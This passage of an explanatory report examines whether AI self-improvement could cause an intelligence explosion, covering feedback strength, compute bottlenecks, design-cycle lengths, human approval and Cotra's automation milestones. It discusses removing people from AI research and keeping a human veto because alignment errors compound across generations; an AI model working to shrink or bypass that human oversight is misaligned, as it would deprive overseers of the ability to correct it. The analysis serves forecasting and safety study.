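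Walsh adds a limit that no hardware can remove. Some problems require computing power that grows faster than exponentially as the problems get larger, and there are others that no ordinary computer can solve. He admits that these results are mostly about worst cases and that shortcuts often work well enough for AI systems. It is unclear whether shortcuts would fail for the problem of designing a better AI system.

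Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially over time, while performance improved only linearly.

Straight-line progress can be slow or fast, depending on the unit. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a straight line in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Walsh, who is as sceptical of the singularity as Thorstad, notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that his argument works for some measures of intelligence and fails for others. For runaway progress, the score on any scale matters less than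 how much a higher score speeds up research.

Finally, Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that defenders of the singularity hypothesis have not supplied it. They could make a weaker claim, for example that progress would accelerate through a few doublings, but they would still need evidence that improvements in AI speed up research enough to keep r above 1.

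### Adding up the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the feedback from its parts. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles if researchers find a way to train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. By one measure, based on how long it takes to train a model as good as the 2019 language model GPT-2, A grew 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

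Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. The first is that they change how easy it is to find the next improvement, even if the same people do the research with the same tools. The model measures this effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of discovery changes when the level of technology, A, rises by 1 per cent. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, which gives a measure of how ideas become harder to find, the problem Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond.

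Better algorithms also produce more capable AI systems, which then help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities: how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, and how much research speeds up with capability. The total is therefore:

total feedback = direct effect of A on research + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on research)

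Progress in A keeps accelerating on its own if the total is above 1. The threshold is 1 because when A is 1 per cent larger, researchers have to improve it 1 per cent faster to keep the same percentage growth. If the elasticities were constant, the total would equal r in the growth law.

As an invented example, suppose that raising A by 1 per cent directly speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent and also makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by another 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, so without more people or chips, growth gradually slows. If AI systems become more useful to researchers, so that each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent instead, the total rises to 1.2 and growth speeds up, even though the direct effect is the same and ideas are still getting harder to find.

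In practice the elasticities change, so a total above 1 today does not guarantee a total above 1 next year. Runaway progress might also not extend to all the capabilities people care about. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which make AI useful in the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, especially in areas such as software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Chalmers gives a similar example, in which programming ability explodes while other abilities do not.

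### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

The paper measures AI's current capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, as have the people and computing power going into research. Each further tripling at the same pace therefore takes roughly three times the research effort. Based on how scores have risen with training compute, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple the research effort without any new people or chips, which requires about 15 per cent more research productivity per point. If Anthropic's researchers became 15 per cent more productive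 by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the company would be at the threshold for self-sustaining progress.

The estimate of how much each point raises engineers' productivity also comes from Anthropic. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have required a nearly twelvefold increase.

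Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But they think the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

This calculation is very rough, as they say themselves, and several of its weaknesses suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent per point. The fourfold increase is the engineers' own impression and very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Engineering productivity is also not the same as research effort, because research includes running experiments, and a faster engineer does not make the computers faster. The two Anthropic figures also match only loosely, because the engineers' survey appeared in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while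 the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

Other weaknesses point the opposite way. Nine per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. The threshold could also be too high. It uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it.

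Research inputs may be more than tripling, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold again. The size of that increase depends on how companies divide their research budgets, and the authors found no public data on how much companies spend to run AI systems for research.

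So the comparison of 9 with 15 is only weak evidence that the total feedback is below 1, and a change in one uncertain input can reverse it. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 also thought a large acceleration unlikely but possible. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more hardware, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a median chance of 8 per cent.

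### Would scarce computing power stop the loop?

The calibration assumes that a loop could run on software alone, with AI systems finding better algorithms for a fixed stock of chips. But researchers test new algorithms by training AI systems with them, which takes a lot of computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of models. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a hundred with the same chips, each researcher would have a hundredth of the computing power for experiments.

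The effect of extra researchers depends on how far thought can replace experiments. If they can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each, research might go perhaps ten times faster. If every idea needs a test of a certain size and the chips are already busy, research will go no faster. Making AI systems more capable would then not speed up research, and the loop through capability would add nothing to the total. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate which case is closer to the truth from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

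Eth and Davidson believe that AI research can get around both the limit on how many experiments the available chips can run and the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch. Better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If that continues, progress in algorithms would itself loosen the bottleneck, because the same chips could run more experiments each year as the number of researchers grew.

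This works only if the improvements help at the scale the available chips allow. Gundlach and colleagues, whose findings Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Many of the new algorithms seem to be better mainly when used with a lot of computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how limited computing power could stall progress. Let T be the computing power available for training and A the quality of the algorithms. Capability is T multiplied by either A or T, whichever is smaller. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. At that point, even brilliant AI researchers could not increase capability by inventing better algorithms until someone built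 more computers.

However, companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a limited supply, as university laboratories already do. A self-improving AI system with a fixed number of chips would be in the same situation.

We can't tell from the evidence which view is right, because it comes from years when computing power was growing fast. By one count, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year. Nobody knows how quickly algorithms would improve if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice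 the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Until someone does this, the case for runaway progress on software alone depends on workarounds that may not be enough.

Computing power can also grow. More capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and these make AI more capable again. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model, the feedback can pass the threshold even if the software loop is too weak to do so by itself. But they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Chips also need data centres, and in the United States local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

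## How short must each design cycle be?

An improvement in AI affects the next round of research only after it is built into a working system, and the growth law leaves out this delay. Two companies could find equally large improvements and still progress at very different speeds if one takes longer to build each new system.

Suppose every generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before, and the first takes 12 months to build. If each later generation also takes 12 months, capability is 32 times higher after five years. If each takes half as long as the last, new generations arrive after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months, and infinitely many fit into 24 months. If the cycles halve only until they reach a floor of one month, capability is 16 times higher after 22.5 months and doubles every month from then on.

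| Time since start | Every cycle 12 months | Each cycle half the last | Halving, with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 22.5 months | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 months | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 36 months | 8 | – | 131,072 |
| 60 months | 32 | – | 2.2 trillion |

The gain per generation is the same in every column. The floor rules out an infinite result at 24 months, but it doesn't make the growth slow.

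### What would make capability infinite

The halving cycles work like Chalmers's speed explosion, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already modelled in 1985. Ord proves that, in general, such cycles take capability to infinity by a definite date only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite period, which he calls the Zeno condition. Second, capability must be able to pass every finite level if the generations go on for ever.

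If every generation takes the same amount of time, the first condition fails, however large the gains are. Only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. This is true whether a generation takes ten years or one second.

Bostrom's assumptions, for example, give r = 2 in the growth law. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, A becomes infinite after one year. If the same rule applies only once a year, A still grows very fast, from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years, but it remains finite after any number of years.

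Small gains are enough if the cycles shrink quickly. If each cycle took half as long as the last, a score that started at 100 and rose by 10 points per generation would grow without limit within 24 months. If the gains also halved each generation, the score would level off and the second condition would fail.

Cycles can also shrink towards zero too slowly for a singularity. Suppose they take 12 months, then 6, 4 and 3, each lasting 12 months divided by the generation number. More than 12,000 generations would fit into the first ten years, but there would be no date by which infinitely many had finished. Ord points out that this rules out a singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If the cycles shrink slightly faster, with 12 months divided by the generation number to the power 1.01, a singularity becomes possible even with gains that dwindle towards nothing.

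That comparison also shows that the infinite date may matter little in practice. If the first cycle takes a year, the slightly faster sequence adds up to about a century. During the first decade, the process without a singularity would seem far more explosive to anyone who lived through both.

Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, even when progress is continuous. His example is dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but A is finite on every date because its logarithm grows exponentially. The growth law cannot describe this case, because under that law any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity.

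The equation would apply if, for instance, A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Few continuous equations give growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Ord argues that such growth becomes the default once each round takes time, because generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero.

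Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity. AI could reach a large but finite level through bigger gains per cycle instead of shorter cycles. A thousandfold improvement in a year could come from ten doublings of about five weeks each, or from one new system a thousand times better than the last. Ord's theorem doesn't show which is more likely, though the modest gains between recent AI models make the ten doublings easier to imagine.

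An infinite value can also mean less than it seems to. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some kind of task, that measure would become infinite, while the percentage of correct answers would reach only 100. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, is somewhat similar. It could go to infinity while the systems still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

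### What takes up the time today

In early 2025, training a leading AI system took about three months, while companies released new frontier models one to two years apart, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most of the interval therefore went into finding improvements, although researchers can prepare the next system while the current one is training. Frontier companies have many plausible ideas, and the research organisation Epoch AI says they spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work at scale.

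Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projected that it would reach nine months around 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029. On that trend, training would take about seven months in late 2026. Longer runs let a company do more training with the same chips.

Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. Improving the hardware takes longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long companies have to wait for more computing power, depending on what they need to buy or build.

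| Step | Approximate time | What faster thinking could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and experiments | Most of the 1–2 years between major models | Produce ideas and code much faster, and choose better experiments |
| Training from scratch | 3 months in early 2025, and rising | Make training more efficient |
| Testing and preparing a release | Weeks or months | Speed up the analysis of results |
| Buying chips | 6 months | Little |
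| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Improve the plans, but not pour the concrete |
| Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years | Little, while the machines are on order |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | Improve the plans |

Designing better chips for existing factories is mostly thinking and simulation, which AI systems could do, but making the chips is physical work. The most advanced equipment for a factory upgrade comes largely from one company, ASML, and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Ord estimates that a successor to the lithography machines that print today's best chips could take decades to develop.

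Some of these times can be shortened. The AI company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Growth can also be fast despite long construction times, because many projects can go on at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. But a round of improvement that requires a new kind of factory still takes four or five years.

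### Releases are not generations

Companies publish their release dates but not their generation times, and a generation can be shorter or longer than the time between releases. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the gains came from further training of that base. A model made this way still completes a cycle if it is better at research than the last one and researchers use it. But if an earlier model had found a better way to train the base itself, researchers could not have used that method until the next base model, several releases later.

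The generation time can also be shorter than the interval between releases, since a company's researchers can use a new model before the public does. Competition affects release dates too. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably chose to release GPT-5 without taking the time to apply its new training methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, an earlier and larger model.

The doubling time of capability does not reveal the generation time either. If each generation takes 12 months, and capability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and rises 16-fold in the third, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. These figures match the halving example, but capability is only eight times higher after 24 months. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, both for training from scratch and for the later training that improves a base model.

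### How far could the cycle shrink?

Suppose a 12-month cycle consists of nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI systems did the research instantly, the cycle would still take three months. To shorten it further, they would have to speed up training as well.

Forethought's note explains how training runs might get shorter. If researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half the computation, they can use that gain to halve the training time instead of building a better system. By the note's rough central estimate, the efficiency of AI software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining means a sixth doubling is needed, all of which goes into shortening training runs. On this reasoning, progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

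The delay is worse if AI systems take over research suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In the note's simple simulation, retraining lengthens an intelligence explosion from 5 months to about 16 if the initial training run takes 100 days, and roughly doubles its length if the run takes 30 days. The simulated explosion still reaches infinity. This doesn't contradict Ord, because the simulation retrains the AI system continuously, with no fixed wait between generations. Real companies would also have to test and deploy each new system.

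Faster progress gives companies an economic reason to shorten training runs. Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be a mistake, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake one that started earlier. This estimate assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware provides 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. If both kinds of progress were ten times as fast, the same calculation would give a limit of less than a month. The recent lengthening of training runs is therefore weak evidence about what companies would do during an intelligence explosion.

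Training and experiments nevertheless contain steps that have to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner. Only better technology, such as faster chips, can do that. For example, he says a robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

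AI systems doing research would also get in one another's way. A million copies are useful only if they can divide up the work and combine their results. Trammell expects copies of an AI system to coordinate better than people do, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But only so many can usefully work together at any given time, and raising that number takes research. If methods of coordination improve too slowly, automating research may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell's argument shows that coordination could become a limit, but nobody has measured how quickly these methods improve, so we don't know when that would happen.

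The shortest cycles skip the slow steps. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks a likely course is for growth to be faster than exponential while AI keeps shortening the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth would continue at a high but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as capability neared some limit.

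### Tools that improve tools

Engineers used short cycles of improvement long before AI took part in research. Hanson described these cycles in a November 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One tool helps to improve a second, the second helps to improve a third, and eventually one of them helps to improve the first. When such cycles are short and the tools help one another a lot, the whole set can improve very fast. Hanson thinks these bursts usually run out quickly, and writes that no more than three in history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

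Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text documents. Engelbart had understood the potential of computers earlier than almost anyone, and he led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had apparently not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this is because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

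Yudkowsky replied that human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not partly because of recursivity, his term for how quickly a team's output becomes an input to its further work. The difference is real, since AI systems that improved their successors would be improving the designers as well as the tools. They would still need the thousands of small insights, though, which depend on trying things out as well as on thinking. The agents that sped up the training of a small language model until their progress levelled off are a recent example of Hanson's pattern. His history is good evidence that a short cycle is not enough for runaway progress, but it contains no case in which the designers themselves improved with every round.

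### Delay as a speed limit

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026) models how delay limits this process. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the average number of people each patient infects. His version, R, combines the same two forces as Cunningham and colleagues' total feedback, and its threshold is also 1. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

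In this model, more researchers and computing power speed up progress but don't change R. They also can't make an improvement's effects grow more than R-fold in one feedback delay, the time the improvement takes to raise research productivity. If R is 2, the effects can at most double in a year with a one-year delay, grow fourfold with a six-month delay, and grow about 4,000-fold with a one-month delay. Growth this fast would need R to stay at 2, but Burtsev expects R to fall as a given approach to AI runs out of easy improvements. A new scientific idea could raise it again.

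In his simulations without feedback, artificial general intelligence (broad competence across a chosen set of tasks) arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest feedback, general intelligence takes 4.5 years and superintelligence another five and a half months. The simulations assume a six-month delay before a system affects research, so in this case superintelligence arrives before any generally intelligent system can contribute. The step from general intelligence to superintelligence therefore depends entirely on what earlier systems contributed. A delay limits how often gains can compound, but it doesn't prevent a very large gain within a single cycle.

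A shorter delay doesn't always lead to faster progress. Burtsev simulates secretive laboratories with a delay of about four months and an open research community with a delay of six. The open community takes 2.8 years to move from general intelligence to superintelligence, while the laboratories take 6.1, because the community's members benefit more from one another's improvements.

Burtsev chose delays that seemed plausible, and he says no one has yet directly measured the strength of the feedback, so the simulated dates are not forecasts. For example, he assumes a one-year delay for competing blocs of countries. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, which suggests that some advances spread faster. Whatever the exact numbers, any feedback delay above zero limits how fast the effects can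 compound.

### How much shorter than today's?

There is no mathematical threshold for cycle length. Cycles that start at ten years and keep halving would produce an infinite result within 20 years, but cycles of a fixed length never would, however short. For finite progress, any threshold is a convention that depends on how much change someone considers enough and how soon it has to happen.

Writers on the singularity set different timescales for self-improvement. Chalmers allows decades for the step from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, which condenses Thorstad's paper, gives AI "years or months at the most" to become many times more intelligent than any human. Ord observes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous.

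Superintelligence, meaning a hundred times human intelligence, would take seven generations to reach if each doubled intelligence, and 49 if each added 10 per cent. Major models now come one to two years apart. At that pace, seven generations would take 7 to 14 years, which meets Chalmers's timescale even if the cycle never shortens, and 49 generations would take 49 to 98 years. To finish within one year, each cycle could last about seven weeks if each generation doubled intelligence, but only about a week if each added 10 per cent.

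The standard "much shorter than today's" also changes over time. If training runs keep getting longer, a cycle too long to count as short in 2025 could count in 2027. Requiring a fixed amount of progress in a fixed period would be a more stable test. The definition needs some limit of this kind, because otherwise a population of robots that improved by natural selection over a hundred thousand years might also qualify.

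The imagined data centre produces four generations of machines a year. If each were twice as intelligent as the last, the machines would be a hundred times as intelligent in less than two years, which is fast enough for almost anyone's definition of a singularity. If each were 10 per cent more intelligent, the same rise would take a little over 12 years. That is soon for Chalmers but slow for anyone who expects a singularity to take months.

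## How much human input can remain?

The condition "without human input" makes more sense if it covers only the work people still have to do while the machines are improving. Taken literally, it would exclude every AI system built so far, because people designed the first machines in any series of self-improving ones, and language models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Using existing text doesn't delay improvement, but a machine that needs new demonstrations from human experts has to wait for them.

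Machines may come to need fewer such demonstrations. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. But in mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

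### Ideas, goals, power and approval

People could still supply ideas, set goals, approve results, or run the power plants and chip factories for the imagined data centre that produces four generations a year.

The singularity claim requires that machines be able to improve themselves without human ideas. If every new design needs an insight from a human researcher, no improvement cycle can be shorter than the time it takes a person to have that insight. People could still contribute ideas, as long as the machines don't need those ideas or wait for them.

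Setting a goal may take almost no time. If the owners tell the machines once to build systems that are better at AI research, every generation can follow that instruction without waiting for further input. But if the owners have to decide each week which problem is worth working on, they are doing part of the research. The claim can therefore allow a goal that people set at the start, but not a research agenda that they have to keep revising.

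Workers at power plants and chip factories keep the computers running but don't design anything. They affect how long a cycle takes only when the next improvement needs new hardware. A definition that ruled out their work would require AI to be self-sufficient, which is a much more demanding condition than designing its successors.

Approval is harder to classify. If a committee takes a month to approve each new system, no cycle can be shorter than a month. Like the one-month floor in the earlier example of halving cycles, this limit rules out an infinite result but still allows explosive growth.

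The delay may grow, however, because each generation could be harder to understand than the last. Suppose the committee needs one month for the first system and twice as long for each one after that. Even if the machines did their own work instantly, the committee would approve only five generations in five years. If capability doubles each time, that is a 32-fold gain, the same as with a fixed 12-month cycle. So human approval is compatible with the singularity claim only if it stays quick as the machines improve.

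People may also want to approve results that the machines could judge for themselves. One reason, which The Decoder attributes to Clark, is that a method for making AI systems behave as intended will accumulate errors from one generation to the next unless it is perfectly accurate. If the method works 99.9 per cent of the time and each failure is passed on, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 95 per cent after 49 generations and 61 per cent after 500. A company might therefore keep a human veto even though it slows the work. The remaining human input would then reflect a decision about safety and be little evidence of what the machines could do alone.

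### Clark's two meanings

Clark (2026) distinguishes two meanings of recursive self-improvement in *Import AI 460*. In what he calls the maximalist version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. He gives this version a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI laboratories begins to speed up in a compounding way, with people still working in them.

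Clark thinks the prosaic version has started at Anthropic. His main evidence is that the company's staff now merge eight times as much code as they did before 2025, though he calls this suggestive, not conclusive. He hasn't yet seen evidence that AI systems can produce creative ideas that change the direction of the field.

In the prosaic version, productivity gains have to compound. If AI doubles a laboratory's productivity once, the laboratory makes progress twice as fast from then on but doesn't keep accelerating. For the gain to compound, the better models produced by the faster work have to raise productivity again. Eight times as much code could come from either a one-time gain or a compounding one, and much of it could have little value.

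The maximalist version, like many other definitions, describes a system's ability and leaves open what people do once the system has it. Among the definitions Cunningham collected, Eth and Davidson's describes AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Davidson and Houlden's requires AI that could replace every human researcher there with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Under both definitions, people could still watch, approve or interfere.

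Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, gives people a role even in the most automated future it describes. In that future, AI systems build their successors and computing power sets the pace, while people move to overseeing and checking the work of a "virtual lab". Clark and Favaro think it more likely for now that AI will do most of the development while people still choose research directions and judge results. They think it unlikely that progress will stall.

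### Cotra's six milestones

Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring human input more exactly, by asking how much output would fall if the people disappeared. In an April 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that the answer has always been 100 per cent in every major sector of the economy. Farmers have far better machines than they did a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would stand still and everyone would starve.

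Machines reach what she calls adequacy in a sector when they can produce something without people, however slowly. They reach parity when removing the machines would slow the sector down more than removing the people would. They reach supremacy when removing the people would make the sector more productive. Chess is already at that stage, since a human partner can only agree with the computer or make its moves worse.

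The table applies these terms to an invented AI laboratory. In each row, 100 represents the progress that people and AI systems make together at that stage, so 100 in the last row could mean much faster progress than 100 in the first.

| Stage | Progress without the people | Progress without the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Nearly full automation | 80 | 10 |
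| Supremacy | 102 | 2 |

The losses don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make one another more productive. At adequacy, for example, the laboratory would lose 95 per cent of its progress without people and 60 per cent without AI. Cotra earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point when firing a leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 per cent. She now places that point somewhat beyond parity and calls the threshold fairly arbitrary.

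Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, so there are six milestones. When she wrote, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, she expected them to get catastrophically stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't have been very surprised if they could manage. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years. Parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, so AI research could reach supremacy around 2031.

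She expects AI production to go through the same stages afterwards, mainly as companies build enough robots and put AI in enough places. These are her best guesses, and she doesn't derive them from a model. They depend heavily on what she expects at parity, when AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

Adequacy would satisfy the words "without human input", but it wouldn't bring about a singularity. A laboratory whose progress fell from 100 to 5 without its people would still produce better machines, but twenty times more slowly. Much shorter cycles require something closer to supremacy, because removing people saves time only at that stage. Until then, a company that wanted the fastest possible progress would keep them.

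### Speeding up with people in the loop

Progress can accelerate even if people still do part of the work on every research project. Suppose a project takes people 100 days. If AI systems do half of the work in almost no time, the project takes 50 days. If they do three quarters of it, the project takes 25 days, and if they do 95 per cent, it takes five. The same people can complete projects at 2, 4 and 20 times the original speed. Research keeps speeding up as long as the share of work left to people keeps shrinking.

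If people's share of the work stops shrinking at five days per project, they become a bottleneck like those Thorstad described, and research can never go more than 20 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, since human review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

The same law weakens one of the company's own arguments. Favaro and Clark write that even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, a conservative reading of their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". People would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would steer far more research than before. But if setting directions takes between 1 and 9 per cent of the original work, the maximum speed-up is between 11 and 100 times. That would be enormous, but the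 acceleration would then stop unless people also got faster at setting directions or needed to do less of it.

A laboratory could therefore have a short intelligence explosion while people still directed it. A 20-fold speed-up would fit two decades of progress at today's pace into one year. For the acceleration to continue beyond that, the human share of the work has to approach zero.

These calculations leave out the growing difficulty of research. If each project brought half as much progress as it used to, a laboratory working 20 times as fast would progress only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow down the rest. They cite a theoretical result by Davidson and colleagues that an explosion could happen despite such tasks if automation spreads fast enough through both software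 and hardware research.

### Slowing down without people

Full automation isn't sufficient for acceleration either, though it would add a great many researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that AI systems as good as experts would cost no more to run than today's.

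Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas that are harder to find. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, λ (lambda) is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when research labour grows by 1 per cent, and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If all the researchers are AI systems, and better software increases their number in proportion, the growth law becomes:

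dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. In both cases, humans do no research in the model.

Averaging estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

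If λ were 0.73 and β were 1, each doubling would take 21 per cent longer than the last. The nine doublings would take about eight years, and the ninth would take 20 months. In one of the three areas, Ho and Whitfill's data allow a λ as low as roughly 0.73 times β. In two of the three, their 90 per cent intervals include values at which a fully automated loop would slow down.

The central estimate is also suspiciously high. A λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery about 2.6 times as fast, although the article mentions that extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. The estimate is probably this high because computing power was growing in the same years, so the measured effect of adding researchers includes progress that came from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the returns to research would be lower with a fixed stock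 of chips. They also list reasons why the returns could be higher, such as the omission of improvements that companies make after a model's initial training.

Removing people therefore removes only one possible limit on speed. Self-improvement could accelerate for years with people doing a tenth of the work, and it could slow from the start even if they do none.

### Work that Claude can do from someone else's goal

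Most of the detailed evidence on how much people still contribute comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and reports on its own staff. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

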